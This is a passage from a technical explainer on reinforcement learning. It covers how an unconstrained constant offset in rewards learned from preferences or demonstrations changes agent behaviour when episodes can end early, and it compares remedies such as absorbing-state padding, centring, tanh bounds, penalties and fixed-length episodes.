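The constant c now affects the predicted preference whenever the two segments have different numbers of live steps. It still cancels if both episodes end after the same number of steps, so a dataset can contain many endings and provide no information about c. As with clips of unequal length, averaging can also make the constant cancel. This happens if the code masks out the padding before averaging, whereas dividing each sum by the nominal length n only rescales the scores.

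In the corridor, take segments of length 3. In clip A the agent walks from cell 3 to the goal, which takes three live steps. Clip B starts in cell 2, reaches the goal in two steps and ends with one step of padding. If a forward move has reward f, the clips score 3f and 2f, and the model predicts that a share logistic(f) of raters prefer clip A. Three candidate rewards fitted the earlier equal-length comparison equally well, and this pair separates them:

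| Forward and back rewards | Share preferring two forward moves to forward and back | Share preferring clip A to clip B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 73% | 62% |
| −1 and −2 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 and 1 | 73% | 88% |

If 27 out of 100 raters choose clip A, the best fit is f = −1, and the agent walks to the goal.

Raters who judge by regret would see no difference between clips A and B, because both contain only optimal moves. They would choose each clip half the time, and the program would set f to 0. That matches the optimal advantage of a forward move, which also leads the agent to the goal.

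Padding gives less information when raters never make mistakes. In a variant of the earlier example, the choice is between giving up for −10 and following a three-step route to the end, and raters compare two-step segments. The route is better than giving up at −3 per step, when it returns −9, but worse at −4, when it returns −12. The segments rank in the same order in both cases: the last step plus padding (−3 or −4), two steps along the route (−6 or −8), then giving up plus padding (−10). Error-free answers therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. Knox and colleagues give a general recipe for such tasks, in which the route is always one step longer than the segments. Answers from raters who make mistakes at the logistic rates do distinguish the cases, because these raters prefer two steps of the route to giving up 98% of the time at −3 per step and 88% at −4.

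### Results with human and simulated raters

Knox and colleagues found the method almost by accident. They gathered preferences for their delivery task in two stages, using segments of three transitions. In the first stage, which supplied 79% of the data, both segments in a pair always had the same number of live steps. The partial-return model performed so badly on these preferences that the researchers collected the second batch solely to improve its performance. They suspected that the model couldn't learn the penalty for each move, and only later recognised this as a case of the general problem with constant reward offsets.

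Some of the new pairs matched a clip that reached an ending on its last transition with one that reached no ending. For the others, the researchers paired a clip that reached an ending on its third transition with a version of the same clip whose window started one or two steps later. The shifted version lost its opening steps and gained the same number of padded steps at the end.

They score policies on a scale where 0 matches an agent that acts at random and 1 is optimal. Trained on the whole dataset, both the partial-return model and the regret model scored above 0.9. Trained on only the first stage, the partial-return model scored −12.7 and the regret model 0.999. The scores were the same when the researchers used both stages but removed only the pairs with early-terminating segments. The other second-stage pairs, in which both segments had three live steps, therefore did not prevent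 the partial-return model's failure.

Judging by the score of −12.7, the fitted constant was almost certainly too high, and the van drove around without finishing. The score is a policy's gain over random behaviour divided by the best possible average return. If the best return is around 40, this policy collected about 500 less than a random agent. Running into a sheep subtracts only 50 from the return and ends the episode, so a loss this large must come from hundreds of extra moves.

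This result comes from one dataset on one task, and the exact failure depends on the constant's value after fitting, so different starting weights might have given a better or worse score. But the comparison isolates the cause well. The researchers computed policies by planning with the known layout, so poor exploration can't explain the result.

Their simulations support the same conclusion. On 100 random grid worlds, the partial-return model did worse without early-terminating segments, while leaving them out had no apparent effect on the regret model. The researchers used 30 other grids to choose a separate learning rate for each combination of model and dataset, so the gap is unlikely to come from a learning rate that favored one condition.

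In their follow-up paper on mistaking advantage for reward, Knox and colleagues tested padding with simulated raters who judged by regret. They used 30 grid worlds and segments of three transitions. The sampler kept segments that ended early in one condition, and rejected them and drew again in the other. The researchers again compared choosing the highest-scoring action in each state with training an agent on the scores as rewards.

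The main text and the figure caption contradict each other about the results of this experiment. According to the main text, padding made a large difference when the scores served as rewards, and no noticeable difference when the agent simply took the highest-scoring action. According to the caption, padding significantly improved results when the agent took the highest-scoring action, at every dataset size except the smallest, and had almost no effect when the scores served as rewards. The contradiction appears in both Knox and colleagues' preprint and the AAAI conference version.

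The main text is very probably right, and the caption seems to have swapped the two methods. A constant doesn't affect the highest-score method, so that method doesn't need padding to correct for one. The conference paper's introduction agrees with the main text, as does the preprint's appendix, which describes poor performance when the scores are used as rewards and the data contain no padding.

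The follow-up also measured how far padding moved each state's highest score towards zero. The shift grew with more data but remained incomplete. The preprint reports a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁷ for most dataset sizes with noisy raters. A paired test on 30 grids cannot produce a value that small, so the test must have counted each state separately, even though all the states in a grid share one fitted function. The direction of the effect is clear, but the p-value overstates the independent evidence for it.

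Knox and colleagues call padding "an ameliorative tactic" in their slides. An estimate of c from a limited number of padded pairs still has some error, and some tasks tolerate almost no error.

### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

Imitation learning has a different remedy for the same problem. Discriminator-Actor-Critic, the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, learns a reward for the absorbing state and counts it forever after termination. If r_T is the reward of the last live transition and r_abs the reward of each later step, the return from that transition onwards is

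$$r_T + \gamma r_{\text{abs}} + \gamma^2 r_{\text{abs}} + \dots = r_T + \frac{\gamma\,r_{\text{abs}}}{1-\gamma}$$

With this convention, a constant added to every reward is harmless, provided it also goes into r_abs. In an episode with T live steps, the live steps together gain c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), and the endless time in the absorbing state gains the rest:

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^T\,\frac{c}{1-\gamma} = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

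The total doesn't depend on T, so short, long and endless episodes all gain the same amount.

Suppose the fit has shifted the corridor's rewards by 2, so each live step has a reward of +1 and the absorbing state has a reward of +2. With γ = 0.9, the last step into the goal is worth 1 + 18 = 19, the same as in the shaping example, so the three-step walk is still best.

This protection is lost if the system learns r_abs but trains the policy with ordinary code that assigns zero reward after termination. The corridor agent then gets the highest return by never arriving. This mistake is easy to make when separate programs fit the reward and train the policy, because each program is correct on its own.

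A preference-based system can use the same idea by giving padding a fitted reward. The score of a padded segment is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{m-1} r_t + (n-m)\,r_{\text{abs}} = \sum_{t=0}^{m-1}(r_t - r_{\text{abs}}) + n\,r_{\text{abs}}$$

The last term is the same for both segments in a pair, so the comparisons determine only how much better or worse each live step is than a step in the absorbing state. Fixing r_abs at zero therefore loses no information. If r_abs has been fitted instead, it can be subtracted from every reward, and ordinary training code can then be used. This also works without discounting, where an endless series of non-zero absorbing-state rewards would have no finite sum. As before, the data must contain padded segments, or r_abs stays at its initial value.

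Kostrikov and colleagues represent the absorbing state with an extra indicator input that is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and they set all the other inputs to 0 there. When an episode reaches a terminal state, their program redirects the last transition to the absorbing state and adds one transition from that state to itself. It does this to both the expert's and the agent's recordings, so the discriminator can learn whether reaching the absorbing state is typical of the expert. The absorbing state receives a high reward if the expert usually finishes and the agent rarely does, but a low reward in a case such as a hopping robot that falls far more often than the expert.

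On the robot-arm task where the usual positive reward had failed completely, this method quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues let the learning algorithm estimate the value after termination through repeated updates, like the value of any other state. They also tried inserting γr_abs/(1 − γ) directly and found it much less stable. They don't explain why, but the multiplier γ/(1 − γ) is a likely reason. At γ = 0.99 it is 99, so a change of 0.1 in the discriminator's output for the absorbing state shifts the target for every final step by 9.9. Repeated updates pass the change on gradually. A reward fitted once to a fixed set of comparisons doesn't change during policy training, so the direct formula should be less risky with such a reward.

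Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, shows how much can depend on the zero that ordinary imitation methods leave after termination. The experiments compared eight formulas for turning the discriminator's output D into a reward, using five expert recordings per task. Results for five of the formulas are below, where 1 is about the expert's level:

| Reward | Range | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
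|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0 and above | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| D | 0 to 1 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| e^D | 1 to 2.72 | 0.56 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | any | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| log D | 0 and below | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.89 |

In HalfCheetah and Reacher, every episode lasts the same number of steps, and all five formulas work. In the other three tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls or otherwise leaves a healthy range of positions, and the choice of formula determines whether the agent reaches expert performance or fails. A larger survival bonus can also hurt performance. Using e^D instead of D adds at least 1 to every reward, and performance drops sharply in all three tasks. Wang suspects that giving such a large reward to behaviour that is clearly not expert harms the early stages of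 learning.

The success of the always-positive formula on these tasks is compatible with Kostrikov and colleagues' results, although Wang concludes that the two conflict. Kostrikov and colleagues saw the formula fail where an agent can end an episode by succeeding, which none of these tasks allows.

Jena and colleagues object that a single absorbing state cannot distinguish between different endings. In their grid worlds, opening either the right or the wrong door ends the episode and leads to the same absorbing state. If r_abs is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, the discounted rewards after the ending total about 50, whichever door the agent opened. The expert recordings are only about ten steps long, so only the rewards from the few steps up to the ending can favour the right door, and these may be too small to outweigh the gain from finishing sooner.

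Their version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic settled on poor policies in environments with wrong endings. It also learned slowly in general, though they had replaced the original learning algorithm with one that can't reuse old experience. Another complaint is that the method requires changes to the environment, which a builder may not control. This matters less in preference-based learning, where the program can pad recordings afterwards.

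One way to answer the main objection is to use a separate absorbing state for each kind of ending, each with its own indicator. In a preference-based system, the program can fix the reward of one of these states at zero and fit the others, as long as raters see padded clips of every kind of ending. A single absorbing state with its reward fixed at zero is enough if nothing of value follows either a delivery or a collision, because the reward for the final transition can still distinguish the two.

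### What raters think happens next

Whether the time after an episode ends has any value depends partly on the raters. Knox and colleagues admit that setting the padding reward to zero adds an assumption about the task that the comparisons don't contain, and that people may not share it. If finishing a job frees a robot for other useful work, a rater may reasonably value the time afterward.

Suppose raters add up rewards and count each step after an ending as worth w. The calculation for r_abs then applies with w in place of r_abs. A program that fixes the padding at zero will fit r − w for each live step, so the live rewards will still reflect the value raters give to steps after an ending.

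If delivery raters think a free van earns 2 per step, an ordinary move has a fitted reward of −3 instead of −1. That is correct if the van goes on to another job, since every wasted move delays it. If the van will be parked, the agent puts too much weight on finishing quickly. In the example with the destination ten moves away and a sheep next to the van, w would have to exceed about 10.1 before the van preferred the sheep. A much smaller error in the other direction can stop the agent from finishing at all. If raters dislike seeing a robot stand idle and count each idle step as −2, each move in the corridor has a fitted reward of +1, and the agent keeps moving forever.

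Different endings can also lead to different futures. A van that has made its delivery can take another job, while one that has hit a sheep may need repairs. If the program fixes the reward for both kinds of padding at zero, only the final transition's reward can reflect this difference. But the right value for that reward depends on how many padded steps fit in the clip, and even the longest clip covers only a small part of what follows. Separate absorbing states avoid this problem because each kind of ending can have its own reward per padded step.

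Anchoring the absorbing state at zero is better justified if raters judge by regret. Every action in an absorbing state leads to the same result, so none is worse than another and the optimal advantage there is exactly zero, whatever the time is worth. The raters' beliefs about the future then affect how they judge the move that ends the episode. A wrong belief can still produce a wrong policy, even though the zero is correct. This is mildly reassuring, because regret predicted the answers in the delivery task better than partial return did.

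The raters in that task had also driven the van through whole episodes, so they had good reason to treat an ending as final. A rater who sees two short videos of a household robot has no such experience. The builder should tell raters what follows an ending and also make it obvious that the episode is over, for example by holding the last frame under a label until the padding ends.

### Time limits are not absorbing states

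All of this applies to terminations. When a time limit cuts off a task that would otherwise continue, the agent hasn't entered an absorbing state, and the training code must not put it in one. The target for a value update depends on how the transition ended and on which convention the reward uses:

| The transition ends in | Reward after termination fixed at zero | Reward after termination learned |
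|---|---|---|
| An ordinary state | r + γV(s′) | r + γV(s′) |
| A cut-off at a time limit | r + γV(s′) | r + γV(s′) |
| Termination | r | r + γr_abs/(1 − γ) |

Here V(s′) is the estimated value of the state the agent was in when the episode reached the limit. Code that resets the environment before reading this state will use the first state of the next episode by mistake.

In the corridor with γ = 0.9, code that mistakes a cut-off between cells 3 and 2 for a termination uses a target of −1 instead of −2.71. With the shifted rewards of +1 and +2, it uses 19 instead of 17.29. The target is too high by 1.71 in both cases, so learning a reward for the absorbing state does not correct the error. In a task with a survival bonus, the target is too low instead, because the code treats a robot that is still upright at the cut-off as if it had fallen.

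The same mistake can damage the reward itself. Kostrikov and colleagues' program adds absorbing transitions only if the last state is terminal. If it also added them at time limits, an untrained agent that wandered until time ran out would fill its recordings with absorbing states from episodes it had failed to finish. The discriminator would learn that absorbing states are less typical of the expert, and their reward would fall just when a high reward should be drawing the agent towards the goal.

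When a time limit cuts off an episode, zero padding can distort the rewards learned from preferences. A van stopped halfway along its route still has a delivery to make, and raters who care about where a clip ends will give it credit for that. Zero padding treats the job as over, so the reward model assigns that credit to the moves the raters saw. The simplest rule is to end every segment at or before a time limit and to pad only after a termination. If the time limit is part of the task itself, segments that run past it should be padded as they would be after any other termination.

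## Setting the constant by normalisation, bounded outputs or regularisation

Padding segments with zeros lets raters' answers determine the constant offset. If a system only compares equally long stretches of live steps, the answers don't determine the offset, but the reward model still has to output a number for every transition. Different constants fit the answers equally well, and Knox and colleagues call the choice between them arbitrary. If the builder doesn't choose a constant, the software's defaults will set it.

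Such a default can come from the network's random initialisation. *imitation* (2022) describes an open-source library of the same name, which includes an algorithm for learning from comparisons. The library's networks end in a linear layer, and PyTorch, on which the library is built, gives this layer a bias with a random starting value. For a layer with 64 inputs, this value lies between −0.125 and 0.125. Equal-length comparisons give the bias no gradient, so it can add or subtract up to 125 over an episode of 1,000 steps. The tutorial for the comparison algorithm normalises the network's inputs, but this does not determine the constant in the output.

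Practitioners commonly restrict the reward model's output by subtracting its mean, squashing it into a fixed range or penalising large values. These methods help keep training stable, but they also affect the constant offset in the reward.

### Subtracting the mean

Christiano and colleagues normalised their fitted rewards to have zero mean and a constant standard deviation. They described this as a typical preprocessing step that was particularly appropriate here because the comparisons don't determine the rewards' constant offset. They don't specify which transitions they averaged over, but in a system that keeps learning, the obvious choice is the agent's recent behaviour.

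Suppose a van has to reach a depot on an open grid. Every move earns −1, including the last, and driving through a pothole subtracts another 100 without ending the episode. Of 100 recorded moves, 99 earn −1 and one earns −101, so the mean is −2. Subtracting the mean changes the reward to +1 for an ordinary move and −99 for driving through the pothole. Because each ordinary move now adds reward, the van does best by avoiding the pothole and never reaching the depot.

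Now replace the pothole with a rare gain, such as a parcel that makes one move worth +99. The mean is 0, so centring changes nothing and an ordinary move still earns −1. In general, if a share p of the recorded steps differ from the ordinary reward by d, an ordinary step earns

$$r_{\text{ordinary}} - \bar r = -p\,d$$

after centring. The true value of an ordinary step does not appear in this formula. If ordinary moves were really worth +1 and the pothole −99, so that the van should keep driving, centring would give the same +1 and −99 as before. The skew of the data sets the sign: a few very bad steps turn ordinary steps into a survival bonus, and a few very good ones turn them into a step cost. If every step earns the same reward, as under the corridor's original −1 per move, centring makes every reward zero, and the agent has no reason to go to the goal or to avoid it.

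Centring also makes a claim about what follows an ending. If m is the mean and the episode has T live steps, the centred return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t(r_t-m)=\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t+\sum_{t=T}^{\infty}\gamma^t m\right]-\frac{m}{1-\gamma}$$

The last term is the same for every trajectory, so centring leads to the same best policy as keeping the original rewards and adding m for every step after the episode ends, forever. In the pothole example, the vehicle would earn −2 per step forever after reaching the depot, which is worse than earning −1 per step by driving around.

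This claim can be reasonable. Christiano and colleagues told people rating Atari clips that they could treat a clip as purely average play if the agent was already dead when it began. But their experiments don't test whether centring finds a good constant, because the researchers removed the episode endings that would have made the constant matter.

### A mean that moves during training

The recorded behaviour changes as the agent learns, so a running mean changes too. The table shows how the delivery task's rewards (−1 for an ordinary move, +50 for a delivery and −50 for hitting a sheep) change when the mean comes from three stages of training.

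| Recent behaviour | Mean | Ordinary move | Delivery | Sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a sheep on every tenth move | −5.9 | +4.9 | 55.9 | −44.1 |
| Delivers on every tenth move | 4.1 | −5.1 | 45.9 | −54.1 |
| Delivers on every third move | 16 | −17 | 34 | −66 |

At first, the clumsy van earns more by driving around than by delivering. If it drives around, its recent moves are mostly ordinary ones, so the mean approaches −1 and the adjusted reward for an ordinary move approaches zero. A delivery is then worth about 51, so the van again has a reason to deliver. A moving mean can therefore remove the survival bonus it created, but only if something besides the constant makes finishing attractive. In the bottom row, the rewards match those from the earlier example of a person who expects a new job after every ending. A van ten moves from its destination and one move from a sheep would again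 hit the sheep.

Subtracting the recent average causes a different problem in a balancing task. Suppose a hopping robot's reward is its speed minus its recent average speed. If that average is 0.2, hopping at speed 3 earns 2.8 per step. Once the robot has hopped at speed 3 for long enough, the average reaches 3 and the same hopping earns nothing. A slightly slower hop then earns a negative reward, so a robot that can't keep up with its recent average does better by falling over and ending the episode.

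How quickly this happens depends on how the software computes the mean. The imitation library's RunningNorm normaliser weights all past data equally. After a million steps at speed 0.2 and a million at speed 3, its mean is 1.6, so hopping at speed 3 still earns 1.4 before rescaling. The library's EMANorm gives recent batches more weight. At its default setting, batches older than the latest 500 carry less than 1% of the weight, so the mean would be close to 3. If each batch contains one step from each of eight parallel environments, 500 batches are 4,000 steps.

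By default, the wrapper described in imitation's *Reward Networks* updates its mean every time it computes a reward for policy training. When a user reloads a saved reward for evaluation or retraining, the mean is frozen unless the user asks for updates. Freezing stops the drift, but it preserves a constant that reflects the final agent's behaviour. With the constant from the middle row of the table, a new van that wanders for 29 moves and delivers on the thirtieth earns −102, while one that immediately hits a nearby sheep earns −54.1. With the original rewards, the slow delivery would earn 21 and the sheep −50.

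The library also lets the user load the same network without its normaliser, which restores whatever constant the fit produced. Changing this setting between two training runs may therefore change which policy is best, even though the fitted network stays the same.

Drift also causes a problem for algorithms that reuse old experience. If the system stores normalised rewards, steps recorded at different times contain different constants. At γ = 0.99, a difference of 0.1 per step changes the value of an endless future by 10. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) recalculated the reward of every stored step whenever it updated its reward model, which greatly improved learning on a four-legged walking robot. Lee and colleagues did this because the whole reward function was changing, but recalculating also gives all stored steps the same constant. A system that normalises with a running mean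 would need to do the same when the mean moves.

### Rescaling without centring

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, without subtracting the mean, preserves the sign of every reward and the ranking of all policies, so it neither corrects a wrong constant nor damages a correct one. In the pothole example, the standard deviation is 9.95, so rescaling alone gives an ordinary move a reward of −0.10, whereas centring first gives it +0.10.

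A tool's name doesn't reliably indicate which of these operations it performs. According to imitation's documentation, its normaliser centres and scales the reward, whereas VecNormalize, a similar tool in Stable Baselines3, only scales it. In the source code of Gymnasium's NormalizeReward wrapper, the opening summary mentions a mean and a standard deviation, but the description of the wrapper itself mentions only an approximately fixed variance. A builder can check any such tool by feeding it rewards that alternate between −1 and −2, since any positive output means that the tool subtracts something.

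Rescaling can still matter if the training algorithm adds its own term to the reward at each step. Lee and colleagues used soft actor-critic, which encourages exploration by rewarding random behaviour, with a weight that started at 0.1 in their experiments. At that weight, choosing evenly among four moves adds 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, per step. This outweighs the penalty for an ordinary move if that move is scored at −0.10, but not if it is scored at −1. With the smaller penalty, such an algorithm could learn to wander at random instead of finishing, even though the rescaling preserved the sign of every reward.

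### Squashing rewards with tanh

Lee and colleagues pass the output of each reward network through the tanh function, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. They say they do this to keep reward learning stable, and they don't present it as a way to choose the constant.

The bound narrows the range of possible constants but usually doesn't determine the constant. If the lowest and highest fitted rewards differ by D, the constant can still vary over a range of width 2 − D. In the corridor, the comparisons imply that a forward move is worth 1 more than a back move. The bound then rules out rewards of −1 for forward and −2 for back, or +2 for forward and +1 for back, but allows any forward reward between 0 and 1. The agent walks to the goal if the forward reward is below 0.5. Above 0.5, a forward move followed by a back move has a positive total, so the agent repeats them forever.

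When the true differences are too large for the range, the bound determines the constant, and the skew again determines its sign. Under tanh, the scores of two clips that differ only in the pothole can be at most 2 apart, so the model can predict that at most 88% of raters prefer the clip without it. If more than 88% do, the fit improves as the pothole's reward approaches −1 and an ordinary move's approaches +1. Nearly every move then earns the maximum reward, even though every move in this task should have a negative reward. If the rare event is a gain instead of a pothole, an ordinary move's reward moves towards −1.

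The published results provide little evidence about this risk. Lee and colleagues tested on tasks from DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World that ran for a fixed number of steps, so a constant could not change the best policy.

### Penalising large rewards

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, address the missing constant directly. Their method doesn't fit a separate reward network. Instead, it learns the value Q(s, a) of each action, from which it can calculate the reward that would explain those values:

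$$\hat r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

The program chooses Q so that these implied rewards predict the raters' answers. Adding a constant to every reward changes the values but not the predicted answers. Hejna and Sadigh point out that the rewards and values can therefore keep growing, and training may never converge. They prevent this by adding a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the average squared reward.

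This penalty is a form of centring. Adding c to every reward leaves the comparison loss unchanged, so only the penalty affects the choice of c. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{d}{dc}\,\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[(\hat r+c)^2]=2\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[\hat r]+c)=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c=-\mathbb{E}[\hat r]$$

If the model can shift all its rewards by the same amount, the best fit has a mean reward of exactly zero for any positive penalty weight λ. A stronger penalty shrinks the differences between rewards but doesn't change that mean.

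The constant therefore depends more on the choice of data than on the strength of the penalty. Hejna and Sadigh give equal weight to the clips that people compared and to a larger set of unlabelled recordings. Suppose potholes make up 5% of the steps in the clips and 1% in the recordings. The combined share is 3%, so an ordinary move gets a reward of +3 before any shrinkage. In the tabular version that they analyse, the penalty counts every state-action pair once, however rarely it occurs. The constant then depends on how many possible moves lead through a pothole, even if the van always avoids them.

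Removing the penalty severely hurt performance with human comparisons. The table gives average scores over five training runs:

| Task | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 73.6 | 10.4 |
| Walker (two-legged robot) | 59.9 | 4.9 |
| Lifting a cube | 87.2 | 52.6 |
| Moving a can | 57.6 | 13.8 |

Hejna and Sadigh suspect that without the penalty, the value estimates exploded. The results show that the method needs some restriction on its rewards, but they don't show that zero is the right mean. The penalty also smooths the rewards and limits their size, and Hejna and Sadigh didn't compare it with a penalty centred on another value. In Hopper and Walker, an episode ends early when the robot falls, so a zero mean is fairly safe as long as good hopping or walking is better than the recorded average. A task that ends in success would be a harder test, because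 positive rewards could encourage the agent to delay finishing.

Weight decay, a penalty on the network's weights, has a less predictable effect on the constant. It pulls an output bias that nothing else trains towards zero, but the rest of the network can still produce rewards with any mean.

### Averaging several reward models

Many systems fit several reward models to the same comparisons and average their outputs. The average's constant is the mean of the models' constants, so it is just as arbitrary. For example, three models might give a forward move in the corridor 0.5, −1 and 2, and a back move 1 less in each case. Their average is 0.5 for a forward move and −0.5 for a back move. If retraining shifts the third model's rewards to −4 and −5, its predictions for equal-length clips stay the same, but the averages fall to −1.5 and −2.5.

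Christiano and colleagues normalised each model separately before averaging. If all the models' means come from the same data, this removes the arbitrary differences between their constants, and the average also has a mean of zero. The result still depends on the skew of the data.

Misaligned constants can also distort corrections for uncertainty. The imitation library includes a wrapper that adds a multiple of the models' standard deviation to their average reward. A negative multiple discourages the agent from taking steps on which the models' rewards differ. The three original corridor models give the same difference in reward between every pair of moves, but their rewards for any one move have a standard deviation of 1.5. Subtracting one standard deviation changes the average rewards from 0.5 and −0.5 to −1 and −2. This happens to give the corridor a sensible step penalty, but the same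 penalty would be harmful when training a robot to stay upright.

### When a convention is enough

If the agent's actions can't affect the length of an episode, as in a fixed-horizon task, the constant can be set by convention. A builder can then centre, bound or penalise the rewards to stabilise training. It is still better to keep the constant fixed while the policy trains, so that old value estimates remain valid.

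If the agent can influence when an episode ends, each convention for setting the constant builds in an assumption about what people want, which raters may never have expressed. Under centring or the squared penalty, the assumption is that an ended episode is as good as an average recorded step. With tanh, it is that the zero reward after an ending belongs halfway between the lowest and highest rewards the model can give.

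Zero-reward absorbing states also require an assumption, but raters can be asked about it, and their answers don't depend on how often potholes appear in the recordings. If comparisons of padded clips set the reward for an ordinary move at −1, as they did in the corridor, it stays at −1 whether the rare event elsewhere in the data is a pothole or a parcel.

Later normalisation can undo this. If the builder fits −1 from padded clips and then applies a normaliser with a mean of −2, the van trains on +1. In imitation, this kind of normalisation applies during policy training, not reward fitting, so it doesn't change the comparison loss. A squared penalty still pushes the mean towards zero, so it can also pull an anchored constant away from the raters' answers.

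After an anchored fit, the simplest approach is to rescale the rewards by a fixed number without centring them. If the training algorithm needs centred rewards, the builder can also subtract m from the absorbing state's reward and count that reward forever, with a discount factor below 1. In the pothole example, the absorbing state then earns +2 per step, more than the +1 for driving around, so reaching the depot is worthwhile again.

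## Fixing episode length, and testing what episode endings give away

A constant reward offset is harmless when every episode lasts the same number of steps, so a builder can avoid the problem by fixing the episode length before collecting any comparisons. Fixing the length also removes the information that endings carry about the task when episode lengths vary. That information can make a method look successful even if it learned nothing from its raters.

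### What an ending reveals

In CartPole, an agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, and the episode ends when the pole falls. Any positive constant reward teaches the agent to balance the pole, because balancing is the only way to collect more reward. CartPole's own reward is +1 on every step. In MountainCar, the episode ends when the car reaches the top of the hill, so any negative constant reward gives the agent a reason to get there. The maintainers of imitation point out that a reward-learning method can solve either task by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. The rest of the information about the task comes from the ending rule, which a person wrote.

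A method can also get that bit right by accident, as when Kostrikov and colleagues reached a third of the expert's return in Hopper with an untrained discriminator. In *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, Amanda Dsouza (2022) tried something similar in small grid worlds and simple 3D mazes. She removed the part of GAIL's training that uses the expert's recordings, which left a network that gave the same negative reward to everything. In environments where only reaching the goal could end the episode before the time limit, agents trained on this reward learned quickly, while a standard version of GAIL that used the recordings failed. The constant reward stopped working in a grid with lava, where both the lava and the goal end the episode.

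Dsouza also tried replacing the network with several hand-picked constant rewards. The agents didn't learn the task from these, although in theory a negative constant should have been enough. She suspects the cause was the difficulty of learning from images, or poor tuning. The failure of a constant reward is therefore weak evidence that episode endings carry no information about the task.

Learning a reward for the absorbing state, as Kostrikov and colleagues recommend, doesn't remove the information that episode endings give away. The maintainers of the imitation library argue that it only lets all methods exploit the endings equally well. That makes comparisons fairer, but the scores still overstate how well the methods would do in a task without such helpful endings.

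The information that episode endings give away is useful when building a robot that stops when it falls, but it makes it harder to tell whether the agent learned anything from the raters' comparisons.

### Making every episode the same length

The simplest way to fix episode length is to let the simulation continue after an event that would normally end the episode. The cart keeps moving after the pole falls, or the agent can stay at the goal or wander off after reaching it. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) built a version of CartPole in which every episode lasts 200 steps and the pole can swing below the track. They could then teach behaviours that the usual ending rule makes impossible, such as spinning the pole like a windmill. Their agent spun it anticlockwise, with the cart in view, for an average of 190 of the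 200 steps.

Another way to fix episode length is to return the agent to the start after the event and keep counting steps, as Knox and Stone did in their endless maze. Suppose a corridor episode lasts ten steps and the agent returns to cell 3 whenever it reaches the goal. If a forward move is worth 1 more than a back move, always moving forward earns 10 more than repeatedly moving back into the wall, whatever constant is added to every reward. But the corridor's original reward of −1 per move no longer works, because every policy now returns −10. The reward has to be higher for moving toward the goal or for reaching it.

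The third procedure is to pad each episode to its limit with steps in an absorbing state. This makes the recordings equally long, but it prevents a wrong constant from changing the agent's behavior only if the padded steps receive the constant too. If the program adds 2 to each move in the ten-step corridor but gives the padded steps zero reward, walking directly to the goal returns 3 and never reaching it returns 10, so the agent stays away from the goal.

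Padding also reveals more than continuing the simulation does. If the reward model has an input that marks the absorbing state, that input still identifies the event that a designer considered important.

Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from all their 2017 experiments so that human feedback would be the agent's only guidance. The standard versions of their robot tasks end the episode when, for example, the robot falls over. The researchers let these episodes continue and added a penalty to the task's true reward for leaving the permitted range. The agent never saw that penalty directly, so it had to learn from comparisons that falling was bad.

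In the Atari games, the agent was not told when it lost a life or when a game ended. The game still restarted, but the learning algorithm treated all the play as one continuous episode. When a program replaced the human raters, it counted a penalty at each hidden ending in every game except Pong.

The imitation library's maintainers now recommend fixed-length environments for evaluating any method that learns a reward. By default, the library stops with an error if episodes differ in length during training with preferences, GAIL or AIRL, a related imitation method. The check doesn't apply to methods that simply copy the expert's actions, since these learn from single transitions and can't exploit episode endings.

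Users can turn the check off. The maintainers accept this for studying the bias itself, for checking that the code runs, and for tasks where the ending is trivial compared with the goal. Their example is a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube in an episode that ends if it falls over, where knowing that falling is bad helps very little with the cube. Even in these cases, they want researchers to disclose prominently that they disabled the check.

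### What a fixed length costs

Ending episodes early speeds up training by cutting off experience that no longer matters. If an untrained agent drops the pole after 20 steps, a fixed 200-step episode spends the other 180 with the pole down. With variable-length episodes, the agent could make nine more attempts in those 180 steps. In Shin and colleagues' recordings of random play, the pole was upright and in view for an average of 23 steps out of 200. Clips cut at random from such recordings mostly show a pole that has already fallen, so fixed-length episodes also waste raters' time unless the program selects clips more carefully.

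The builder also has to decide what happens after the event, and how bad the event is for the agent depends on which of the three procedures they choose. If the episode continues, an agent that falls loses the time it takes to get up again. If the agent is reset within the episode, it loses only its progress, and the reset may even help if it was stuck somewhere worse than the start. Padding makes the event permanent. None of these suits every task, and what a simulated robot does while thrashing on the floor may bear little resemblance to what a real robot could do after the same fall.

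The same question arises when the agent succeeds. Dsouza notes that in fixed-length versions of goal tasks, the agent can still take the same actions after it reaches the goal, and it is unclear which of them is best. Raters may then see clips of an agent shuffling around the goal and not know which to prefer. Unless the instructions cover this case, the reward will reflect whatever each rater guessed.

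Fixing the episode length during training leaves the constant arbitrary, but makes it irrelevant as long as the length stays fixed. If someone later uses the fitted reward in a version of the task where episodes can end early, the constant can again determine whether the agent finishes.

### Paired tasks that expose a bias

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) presents a set of small tasks that each test for one fault. The paired tasks EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− both have three states and a limit of ten steps. The agent moves from the first state to the second, where it can either go back or move to the third state, which ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best policy is to keep moving between the first two states in EarlyTerm+ and to end the episode as soon as possible in EarlyTerm−.

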